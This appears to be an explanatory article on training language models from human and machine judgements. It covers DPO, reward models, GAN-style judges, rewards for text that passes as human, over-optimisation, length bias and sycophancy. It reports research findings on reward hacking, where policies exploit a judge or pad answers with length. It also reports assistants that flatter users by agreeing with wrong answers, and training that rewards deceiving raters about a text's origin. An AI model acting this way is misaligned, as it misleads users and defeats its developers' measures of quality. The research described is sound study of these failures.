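A developer can train the policy directly on the stored pairs, without using a reward model or generating answers during training. At first, the policy is identical to the starting model, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.5 requires the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one to rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148. The chosen answer could become about 12 times as likely and the rejected one about 12 times less likely. But the loss depends only on how the two likelihoods change relative to each other, so it also falls if both answers become less likely and the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

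Undisputed labels can also make DPO overfit, according to a warning by Azar and colleagues that Sun and colleagues cite. When the choices in the data contain no randomness, no finite gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero, however high β is. With a separate reward model, the KL penalty applies later, when the generator is trained, and is balanced against the finite scores the reward model has learned.

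Another disadvantage of DPO is that it leaves the developer without a convenient way to score new outputs, for instance to pick the best of several generated answers. Sun and colleagues also cite work by Ivison and colleagues in which training with a separate reward model gave better results than direct methods.

### How a 70:30 split becomes near unanimity

Suppose again that 70% of raters prefer the rhymed goldfish poem and 30% the freer one. The reward model's loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals 0.7, at a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The scores then describe the raters exactly. If the starting model writes either poem with equal probability, the best policy writes the rhymed one with odds of

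e^(0.85/β) = (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

| Penalty weight β | Share of rhymed poems |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

The policy matches the raters only at a weight of 1. At 0.1, even a 55:45 split among raters would become 88:12. The starting model's probabilities also matter less as the weight falls. If it had written the rhymed poem only 20% of the time, the best policy would write it 58% of the time at a weight of 0.5 and over 99.9% of the time at 0.1. The same arithmetic applies to DPO, which has the same optimal policy.

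The effect of these weights depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores and then used weights of 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts, so low values do occur, but they can't be compared directly with those in this table. Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum, so a real policy may be less extreme than the optimal one.

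The sharper policy pleases more people on average. If users resemble the raters and each gets one poem, always rhyming satisfies 70% of them, while copying the raters' proportions satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. But the sharper policy disappoints the same 30% every time, and a user who asks again is very unlikely to get the other kind of poem.

### Whether reward models need Bradley-Terry

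Sun and colleagues asked whether the Bradley-Terry loss is necessary. They proved that, given enough comparisons and some assumptions about how smoothly quality varies, a network trained with this loss comes close to the true differences in quality. They then argued that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, a weaker requirement they call order consistency. This is enough for a developer who generates 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect which answer ranks first.

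An ordinary classifier can rank answers. It learns from individual answers, each labeled as the winner or loser of its comparison, and its confidence that an answer is a winner serves as that answer's score. Developers can therefore use standard software, including decision-tree methods.

The argument applies to picking the best of a batch but is weaker for training with a KL penalty. A reward model that doubled the score gap between the goldfish poems would leave their order unchanged but still produce a very different policy at most penalty weights. A developer could adjust the penalty weight β to correct for a uniform doubling, but not for gaps that are too large in some places and too small in others.

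Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used three open language models, each with and without extra training on example answers, and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The researchers took labels from existing reward models, treated those models' scores as the truth, and added random errors, mostly on close pairs, to imitate human raters. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to a prompt, and the researchers checked how highly the "true" reward model scored the picks.

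The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With more errors, the classifiers' results deteriorated less. When label quality was held constant and the number of labels rose from 5,000 to 40,000, the classifiers stayed ahead and gained more consistently from the extra data. Real labels may well have an error rate above 10%. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's raters implies that they went against the majority on between 16% and 27% of pairs, although some of that disagreement will have been a matter of taste, not error.

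Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so raters make many errors when choosing between them. Sun and colleagues improved their reward models by pairing answers to different prompts, which differ more in quality on average. The gain was large when they had deliberately chosen two middling answers for each prompt, and smaller when they had chosen the best and worst of ten, because those pairs already differed enough. Randomly chosen answers were more like the middling pairs, so pairing across prompts might also help with ordinary datasets.

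People have no single scale for judging answers to unrelated prompts, so they would find comparing them much harder than the simulated raters did. The experiments therefore give clearer support for making the answers to each prompt more varied, which doesn't change the rater's task, than for mixing prompts.

### A reward model that votes on Arena

In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model to rank new language models before people have voted on them. Arena trained the reward model on millions of its users' votes. It says that a ranking now takes less than an hour instead of days, and that it labels the scores as automatic until enough human votes have come in.

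To score a new model, AutoEval takes prompts and answers from live comparisons on the site. The new model answers each prompt, and its answer replaces one of the original two. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference between the scores into a probability, which counts as a fraction of a vote (0.62, for example). Arena adds these fractional votes to the human votes for all the other models and calculates scores in its usual way.

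To test the reward model, Arena trained it on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to every model released afterwards. The automatic ranking correlated with the human one at more than 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval identified the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. Arena also says its reward model predicts human choices between texts 8 to 10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini 3 do when prompted to compare outputs as LLM judges.

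These figures come from Arena, which has an interest in promoting the product. Arena doesn't say how often any of the models was right, or whether the 8 to 10% is a difference in percentage points. The reward model also had the advantage of training on votes from the same site, while a general-purpose model isn't trained specifically to predict what Arena's users like. A comparison with a language model trained on the same votes would be fairer. Still, testing only on models released after the training data ends is a sound precaution, and the results make AutoEval credible for its stated purpose, shortlisting models before a full human test.

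### Why a good ranking doesn't make a reward model safe to optimise

A reward model can rank models well even when its scores for many individual answers are wrong. Suppose each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, which is more than the gap between the two goldfish poems. A ranking compares each model's average score, and over 2,500 prompts the typical error in that average is only 1/√2,500, or 0.02, because most of the random errors cancel out.

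Training looks for the answers with the highest scores, so it favors answers that the reward model scores too high. If a policy writes 500 equally good answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the top-scoring one, its score will be about 3 points too high on average. The developer has selected the reward model's largest overestimate, much as a company that tests many equally good variants on a leaderboard selects the luckiest. Systematic mistakes are worse, because a policy can learn to exploit them. If the reward model overvalues a feature that all current models use about equally, their ranking barely changes, but a policy in training can produce more and more of that feature.

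Stiennon and colleagues tested this directly by training a series of summarisation policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asking raters to compare the results with human summaries. Moderate optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the predicted quality kept rising, but raters preferred the summaries less often. This over-optimisation eventually left the reward model's scores negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

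Arena's test doesn't cover this situation, since the models it used had presumably not been trained against Arena's reward model. If developers could train against it, the correlation of 0.98 might fall. The same doubt applies to benchmarks that measure how many human choices a reward model predicts. Lambert calls such accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because it stands in for the quality of the policy, which itself stands in for what people want. To find out whether a reward model is safe to train against, a developer has to train a policy on it and then ask people to judge the policy's outputs.

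### Where human comparisons still enter training

Developers don't need raters for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem or code that has to pass a test. They can also build preference pairs without people. Lambert gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean, once with the instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without. A program confirms that the first answer obeys the instruction, so that answer is labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. He says that for narrow skills like this, such pairs can work better than pairs that people have judged for overall quality.

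Human choices are still a direct source of reward where no such check exists. Examples include paid raters' comparisons in HelpSteer3, ChatGPT users' clicks and Arena's votes on images. Lambert calls Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, which support the company's open Nemotron models, the best public examples of human preference data. Arena combined its votes with explicit criteria, so one reward can include both votes and written standards.

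In other projects, people's choices shape or check an automatic grader. Lv and colleagues used experts' choices between research reports to learn rubrics, which are written lists of criteria tailored to each question. TrustRoboReward used a language model to make the comparisons, and preferred these to the model's scores because the comparisons had matched human experts' rankings more closely. Weng and colleagues needed people only at the end, when three colleagues compared the trained model with the original on 150 prompts.

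In these examples, people judge fewer outputs than the automatic graders do, but their choices still serve as the standard for the graders or the finished model. It is unclear how far this holds at the largest companies. Lambert describes collecting preference data as the most opaque part of post-training, and says that contracts with suppliers often forbid companies to publish the data they buy. OpenAI has published a description of how its models should behave, but outsiders can't compare it with the raters' choices or see how strongly those choices influenced the models.

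## Training directly on judgements of realism

Reward models usually learn which outputs people prefer. A generator can also learn from judgements of whether its output seems real. Most methods that do this use a network instead of a person to make those judgements.

### A network as the judge

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an item such as an image. The discriminator receives either a real image or a generated one and returns D, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following value and the generator to lower it:

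V = average of log D(real) + average of log(1 − D(generated))

If a real image gets 0.9 and a generated one 0.2, the two terms add up to −0.33. If the generator improves until its image gets 0.5, the total falls to −0.80. The networks take turns, and in the original experiments each made one update per turn.

This works because the discriminator is itself a network. A computer can calculate how D would change if any pixel became slightly lighter, and from that how to change the generator's weights to raise D. These rates of change form the gradient. Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects almost every fake, and log(1 − D) is so flat there that the generator learns little. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest maximising log D instead, which makes the gradient 99 times as large at D = 0.01.

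For a given generator, the best possible discriminator returns

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

so a kind of image that is three times as common among the real images as among the generated ones gets 0.75. Once the generator produces every kind of image as often as it occurs in the real data, D is one half everywhere, the counterpart of a fool rate of one half. There is a proof that training can reach this point, but *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that it doesn't apply to deep networks, because it depends on a mathematical property (convexity) that they lack. In practice, a generator can collapse onto a few outputs, especially if it trains for too long against a discriminator that hasn't caught up.

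### Crowdworkers as the judge

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to imitate real examples, but people accept a wider range as realistic. A listener may hear a processed voice as human even though nobody has that voice. Fujii, Saito and colleagues (2019), in *HumanGAN*, tried to capture this wider range by replacing the discriminator with crowdworkers. The discriminator's output, D(x), becomes the degree, from 0 to 1, to which people accept a sound x as natural. Training tries to raise the total of D(x) over the generated sounds, and the formula doesn't include real recordings.

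The difficulty is that people can't supply a gradient. Nobody can say how much more natural a vowel would sound if one number in its description rose by 0.01. HumanGAN estimates the answer from comparisons. The computer takes a generated sound x and draws a small random change Δx from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It then plays a listener two versions, x + Δx and x − Δx. The listener says which is more natural on a five-point scale, which the computer converts to a number a between 1 (the first is much more natural) and −1 (the second is). After R such comparisons of the same sound,

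gradient at x ≈ (1 / (2σ²R)) × sum of (a × Δx)

The formula works because, for small changes, the difference in naturalness between the two versions is about twice the slope in the direction of Δx. Multiplying by Δx and averaging over many random changes gives 2σ² times the gradient, so the formula divides by 2σ². (The HumanGAN paper has σ in place of σ², which makes no difference in its experiment, where σ is 1.)

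Suppose two numbers describe a sound, σ is 1, and a listener makes two comparisons. For the change (0.6, −0.2), the listener finds the first version somewhat more natural, so a is 0.5. For (−0.4, 0.8), the second version is much more natural, so a is −1. The sum is (0.3, −0.1) + (0.4, −0.8), or (0.7, −0.9), and dividing by 4 gives (0.175, −0.225). The first number should therefore increase and the second should decrease. The computer then works out how to change the generator's weights, as in an ordinary GAN.

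### One vowel and 2,000 comparisons

Fujii and colleagues tested this on the Japanese vowel /a/, using recordings of 199 women. They described each vowel's spectrum with 513 numbers, then reduced these to the two combinations that varied most between speakers. All other features of the voice came from one average speaker. A vowel lasting five milliseconds is too short to judge, so they repeated it 200 times to make one second of sound.

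Before training, 96 listeners rated sounds from all over this two-dimensional space. They accepted a wider range of sounds than the real voices covered, which supports the idea behind HumanGAN. The generator, a tiny network with about 40 adjustable numbers, then learned only from listeners' comparisons. Over four rounds, its vowels moved towards the areas that listeners had rated as natural. Vowels made from fresh random numbers also improved, so the improvement extended beyond the sounds that listeners had compared.

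Each round used 100 sounds and five perturbations per sound:

100 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 comparisons

Each comparison involves two seconds of audio, so the total is a little over an hour of listening, not counting the ratings collected beforehand. That is practical for one vowel, but five perturbations of the full 513-number spectrum would explore at most five directions and give no information about the other 508. Keeping the same ratio of perturbations to dimensions would take 513,000 comparisons, or 285 hours of audio. Text is also harder to perturb, because a poem has no obvious pair of tiny, opposite changes.

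### How the human gradient fails

The gradient estimate depends on listeners hearing a difference between the two versions. If σ is too small, the versions sound the same, every answer is "equal" and the estimated gradient is zero. If σ is too large, the versions are too far apart for the judged difference to approximate the slope at the sound between them. Fujii and colleagues tried several values and chose 1.

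The gradient also vanishes when a sound is far from natural, because listeners can't choose between two noises that are equally unlike a voice. The team avoided this by restarting the generator with new random weights until its first sounds fell in a promising area, which they found using the 96 listeners' ratings. They therefore didn't find a starting point from the comparisons alone, and might never have done so in a space too large to map beforehand.

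A generator that avoids both problems can still collapse, because it would get the highest possible total by producing the most natural vowel every time. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator would learn to recognise this repeated output as fake, because real data vary more. HumanGAN's listeners only hear two versions of one sound, so they can't notice that all the sounds are alike. HumanGAN also has no KL penalty to keep the generator near a varied starting point. Its final vowels were varied partly because training stopped after four rounds.

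### What the successors changed

HumanGAN couldn't produce a particular vowel on request. *HumanACGAN* (Ueda, Fujii and colleagues, 2021) added a second question to each comparison, so listeners said which version was more natural and which sounded more like the requested vowel, /i/ or /e/. Training gave the second answer twice the weight of the first. Ratings rose on both questions after 1,000 pairs and 2,000 answers, but vanishing gradients, collapse and scale were still problems.

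Ueda, Takamichi and colleagues (2023), in *HumanDiffusion*, dealt with collapse by changing how the model produces sounds. They took 100 real vowels, chose three points around each, and played listeners 20 perturbed pairs per point, 6,000 pairs in all. The 150 listeners rated each sound separately on a slider, which records how natural it is as well as which of the two is better. A network then learned to predict the naturalness of any sound and its gradient. To produce a vowel, the computer starts from a realistic one and repeats a small step many times:

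new x = x + (ε²/2) × gradient of log D(x) + ε × random noise

The gradient moves the sound towards what people accept, and the noise keeps it varying within that range, so the results don't all end up at the single most natural vowel. For sounds too poor to compare, the team added an artificial pull back towards the real ones.

The resulting vowels had about nine times the variance of the real ones, yet 40 listeners rated them 69 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for the real range. When the team trained a HumanGAN for comparison, it collapsed unless they stopped training early. That run used the learned network's gradients instead of live listeners, so it confirms the flaw in the objective but doesn't show how soon real listeners' answers would have caused a collapse.

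### What a learned judge saves and loses

The comparison run had 10,000 rounds, so at the original experiment's 500 comparisons per round, live listeners would have had to make five million comparisons. The network needed only one set of 6,000 rated pairs, after which it could supply any number of gradients, each covering every dimension at once. It is a reward model for naturalness and, as reward models usually are, it is less reliable on sounds unlike those that people rated.

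An ordinary discriminator is cheaper still, because items can be labelled automatically as real or generated, without paying anyone. But these labels record only an item's origin, not whether it sounds or looks right to people. A discriminator can reject an image because of a faint pixel pattern that nobody would see, and training will then remove the pattern without making the image more convincing to people. It can also reject unusual items that people would accept, such as the processed voices that HumanGAN was meant to include.

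### A language model as its own opponent

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) also relies on free labels of origin. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) developed it for text in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. SPIN starts with a model that has already learned to imitate a set of reference answers. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, and training treats the reference answer as chosen and the model's as rejected. The improved model then writes new answers, and the process repeats. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) explains that the loss is identical to that of DPO, with the model from the previous round as the starting model.

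In GAN terms, the old version of the model is the generator, and the new version is the judge, which learns to tell the old version's answers from reference answers. Both are the same network at different stages. Chen and colleagues prove that training reaches its optimum only when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the references.

Applying SPIN to a seven-billion-parameter model with 50,000 prompts raised its average on a set of standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16. More supervised fine-tuning either did not improve the model or made it worse. The SPIN result was comparable to that of a model trained with DPO on 62,000 extra preference pairs.

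The reference answers in the SPIN paper came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated with ChatGPT, although the paper describes them as human. In the paper's own example, about how people commute in Southampton, the reference answer begins "I don't have access to current data", a typical chatbot phrase. The model in this experiment was therefore learning to write answers that could pass for another model's. SPIN would work the same way with human answers, but its labels would still indicate only who wrote each answer, so it would train against the model's answer even when that answer was the better of the two.

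### Detectors and language models as rewards

Recent projects use existing detectors or language models as judges. *RealGen* (2025) trains an image generator to make its pictures look like photographs. Two detectors of fake images score how real a picture seems, and a third program scores how well it matches the prompt. The system puts the three scores on a common scale and adds them. The third score is necessary because a realistic picture of the wrong thing would score highly on both detectors.

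*Echo-N1* (2025) describes an attempt to make a chatbot sound more human. A language model judged whether each sentence came from a person or a machine, and these judgements determined the reward. The reward kept rising during training while the chatbot's sentences became stranger, so the team trained its own judge for the task.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, met a similar problem when training a model to imitate particular users of chatbots and Reddit. Their judge, a large language model, read a user's earlier messages and two possible replies, one of them real. It gave a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the user's) to 7 (the generated one is). The reward was

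r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

so scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earned the same 0.67. In early experiments without the cap, the model had learned to write replies that the judge found much more human than the real ones, which the team took as a sign that it was exploiting the judge.

They then tested the model on 360 people, who made 600 judgements in each condition. These are the shares that took the generated reply for the real user's:

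| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for passing as the user | 57% | 50% |

Training against a machine judge can therefore also make text more convincing to people. On Reddit, though, rewarding similar content worked about as well. If the aim was to make the text indistinguishable, the 57% for chat is too high, because it is above chance.

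Training against a fixed judge is particularly risky. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that a discriminator trained only once made simulated users easier to tell from real ones, and that several rewards for naturalness did worse than no such reward. This is close to the failure Goodfellow and colleagues warned of in 2014, when a generator trains too long against a discriminator that doesn't keep up.

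The model being imitated can also serve as the judge. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a small model earned a reward when a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, mistook the small model's answer for its own. The small model was not given the correct answers, yet its accuracy rose by 5 to 13 percentage points on tests of common sense, mathematics, programming and database queries. DeepSeek was more likely to identify correct answers as its own, so the reward partly depended on correctness. Small edits that made an answer wrong lowered the reward more than adding an irrelevant line did.

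In a single run with GPT-5 Mini as the judge, measured accuracy on mathematics fell from 56% to 33%, while the share of answers that GPT-5 Mini claimed as its own rose from 85% to 88%. The small model had begun to write its final answers in a notation that the scoring program didn't accept. Its mathematics may not have got worse, but the reward didn't reflect the problem with its notation.

### Whether a machine can stand in for human judges

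Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, compared people and machines as judges of the same conversations. They took 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's live games and had detectors and language models identify which conversation in each pair was with a person. The commercial detector GPTZero was right 89.4% of the time when it read only the witnesses' messages. The best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 77.9% of the time, and the original interrogators 54.6%.

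The conditions weren't equal. The interrogators had to think of questions and decide within minutes, while the machine judges were given finished transcripts of the questions and answers. The best machine judges were also newer than the chatbots they judged and may have been trained on text from those chatbots. Other machine judges did badly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was right only 39.9% of the time.

Personas account for most of the errors by people and by the best language models:

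| Judge | Chatbot without persona | Chatbot with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The persona hardly affected GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in word choice. But GPTZero was right on only 59% of the pairs with ELIZA, whose simple rules produce text unlike a modern language model's. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues suggest that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general.

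The most accurate judge is best for identifying where a text came from, but predicting whether people will be fooled requires a judge that makes the same mistakes they do, and high accuracy is then a drawback. If GPTZero is right on 89.4% of pairs and people on 54.6%, they can both be right on at most 54.6% and both be wrong on at most 10.6%, so they agree on at most 65%. The limit for Claude Opus 4.6 is 77%. Its drop in accuracy with personas makes it look more like a human judge, but the published averages don't show whether it misjudges the same conversations as people do.

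### Two targets

Chatbots that fool people don't necessarily fool a detector, and vice versa. In these conversations, ELIZA got past GPTZero in 41% of its pairs but seldom fooled the people in the live games. The chatbots with personas fooled people about 60% of the time but rarely got past GPTZero. Training a generator against GPTZero would therefore reward changes to its word statistics, whether or not readers noticed them. If the training signal were people's verdicts, it would reward slang and a shy personality, even if the word statistics stayed the same.

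Rewarding a generated text for passing as human also rewards it for giving the rater a false belief about its origin. Preference rewards don't require that belief, because a rater can prefer a summary while knowing that a machine wrote it. A chatbot that admitted to being a machine would lose the reward for passing as human every time. Wording the question differently can avoid this. HumanGAN's listeners said which sound was more natural, and they could answer honestly while knowing that both were synthetic.

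Deceiving another program does no harm, as when a simulated user helps to test a chatbot. But Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained to pass for a particular person is well suited to impersonating that person, and that criminals could use it for fraud. They recommend watermarks and better detectors. Detectors will be less useful for this if developers also use them as rewards, because that trains generators to evade them.

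## Rater errors that training amplifies, and the corrections tried

A reward model learns whatever predicts the raters' choices, including their mistakes. Careless clicks favour long answers about as often as short ones, so they mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but even a small bias in one direction remains.

Suppose that when two answers are equally good, raters pick the longer one 55% of the time, and that the longer answer typically has 50 more words. To predict this, the reward model has to score the longer answer about 0.2 points higher. If it adds 0.2 points for every 50 words, an answer with 200 extra words gains 0.8 points and is predicted to win 69% of the time, even if no rater saw an answer that long. Extra words raise the score on every prompt, so training makes the policy's answers longer. A weak KL penalty makes this worse because it lets the policy follow even a slight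 majority preference almost every time.

### Over-optimisation

A reward can be wrong either because the reward model mispredicts what raters would choose or because the raters choose the worse answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of the first error. This effect, over-optimisation, occurs when optimising too hard against a learned model harms the true objective. Stiennon and colleagues had seen it earlier with summaries.

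Measuring this with human raters would take a great many labels, so the team used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team treated its scores as the truth, or "gold" scores. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised against these models by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n answers.

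The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas describe the gold score well. They use the distance d between the policy and its starting point, which is the square root of the KL divergence:

best of n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the early benefit of optimisation and b how quickly it wears off. The benefit peaks where the slope is zero, at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n sampling and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. This corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and sampling more than that gives worse results. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

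Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although this may depend on the training settings.

Random errors in the reward model's scores don't explain why the gold score falls. If each score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, quality still rises, but only half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise is of another kind or the fall has another cause. A feature that the reward model overvalues, such as length, would be enough to cause it.

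Training directly on the pairs, as DPO does, doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits such methods when GPT-4's preferences are used as the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the turning point must depend on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. A distance that was safe with one dataset may therefore be too far with a smaller one.

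These curves don't measure raters' mistakes, because the gold model is correct by definition. A reward model that predicted raters perfectly would eliminate over-optimisation in this sense, but it would still reproduce every error they make.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: WebGPT, which contains human comparisons of long answers to questions; Stack, which uses upvotes from the Stack Exchange technical sites; and RLCD, whose preferences were generated by a program.

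| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row comes from comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, the two sets scored almost the same, so nearly all the gain came from writing longer answers.

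The human raters behind WebGPT only slightly preferred longer answers, and much of the amplification had already happened in the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's predictions during training. For most pairs it predicted close to even odds, and where it predicted a clear preference, it usually favoured the longer answer, even when that prediction was wrong. Length is easy to detect in any answer, so it is much easier to learn from 20,000 pairs than accuracy or relevance.

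The team then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Language models simulating raters preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Length can't be the whole reason, because the rule's WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers. The simulated raters may also favour length.

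Attempts to correct the reward had mixed results. One attempt removed pairs from the data until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack this worked well. The new answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before any training, and the simulated raters preferred them to the standard ones 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data picked the right answer only 52.6% of the time, so it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the scores still correlated with length at 0.62 after balancing.

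Penalising length directly in the reward made training fail on two of the three datasets. Rescaling the rewards shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no drop in preference, but on RLCD the simulated raters preferred the resulting outputs to those from standard training only 41% of the time. For direct methods such as DPO, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that a length correction doesn't fix over-optimisation and may make it worse. A likely reason is that the model learns to exploit another feature that raises the score.

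Someone must identify a feature, such as length, before a correction can target it. Lian and colleagues add tied pairs for generated videos, which avoids this step but depends on a clear standard for which videos are acceptable.

### Subtracting style from a ranking

A leaderboard can correct for length and formatting after the votes are in. The analyst adds a style term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

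P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + c(x_A − x_B)))

Here x measures a feature of each answer, such as its length or its number of headings and lists, and c is the effect of that feature on voters. The analyst estimates c together with the scores, which is possible because each model's answers vary in these features. When a usually brief model writes the longer answer, the analyst can see from the votes how much the extra length helped.

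Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, or 70 points on Arena's scale. A's answers are typically 100 words longer, and across all the votes, 100 extra words add 0.25 to the log-odds of winning. Subtracting this leaves 0.16, or 27 points, so A should win about 54% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

Those 100 words might be padding, or they might contain the step that makes a recipe work. The votes don't show which, so c includes any real value that comes with length, and subtracting it penalises a model whose answers are long for a good reason. The adjusted score estimates only which model voters would prefer if both wrote in the same style. Users get a model's answers in its own style, so they may care more about the unadjusted score when choosing one.

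The term can also have the wrong shape. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters preferred longer answers only until the answers began to repeat themselves, a pattern that a straight-line term can't represent. Any feature the analyst leaves out, such as cheerfulness or flattery, still affects the score. This matters because developers can tune a model to a site's voters. In April 2025 LMArena described Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry as customised "to optimize for human preference", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

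### Confident mistakes

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority, then asked crowdworkers on Prolific to mark factual errors. The researchers checked part of the sample themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

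| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found the most there. The researchers' figures work out to only 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the assertive answers may not have been less accurate. The difference between the crowdworkers' and researchers' judgments is much too large to be due to chance, though the researchers knew what they were testing.

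Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay gave them little reason to. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. Median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Asking raters about errors separately helps only partly. As an attention check, the team included answers to the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also rated them as less factual, though an off-topic statement can still be true. Their overall impression had apparently influenced how they judged specific errors. However, raters who checked for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that reflected those errors more closely, so testers can put the checklist before the overall question.

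The evidence that training increases confidence is weaker. Assertiveness and overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68, but good answers may sound more assured. Llama 2, trained on a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary, and a comparison of five models that differ in many other ways can't show that preference training was the cause.

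Penalising confidence would have drawbacks. When told to be cautious, the models refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, and a confident tone is useful to readers when the answer is right. The error is confidence that doesn't match accuracy, which only someone who knows the facts can detect.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

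To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They fitted a formula to predict the rater's choice from these features, and it was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Raters favoured truthful answers, but matching the user's beliefs was also consistently among the strongest predictors of their choice. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

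A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the most convincing of 4,096, and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up. The crowdworkers also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so when they chose the agreeing answer, they had been persuaded by it rather than flattered. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

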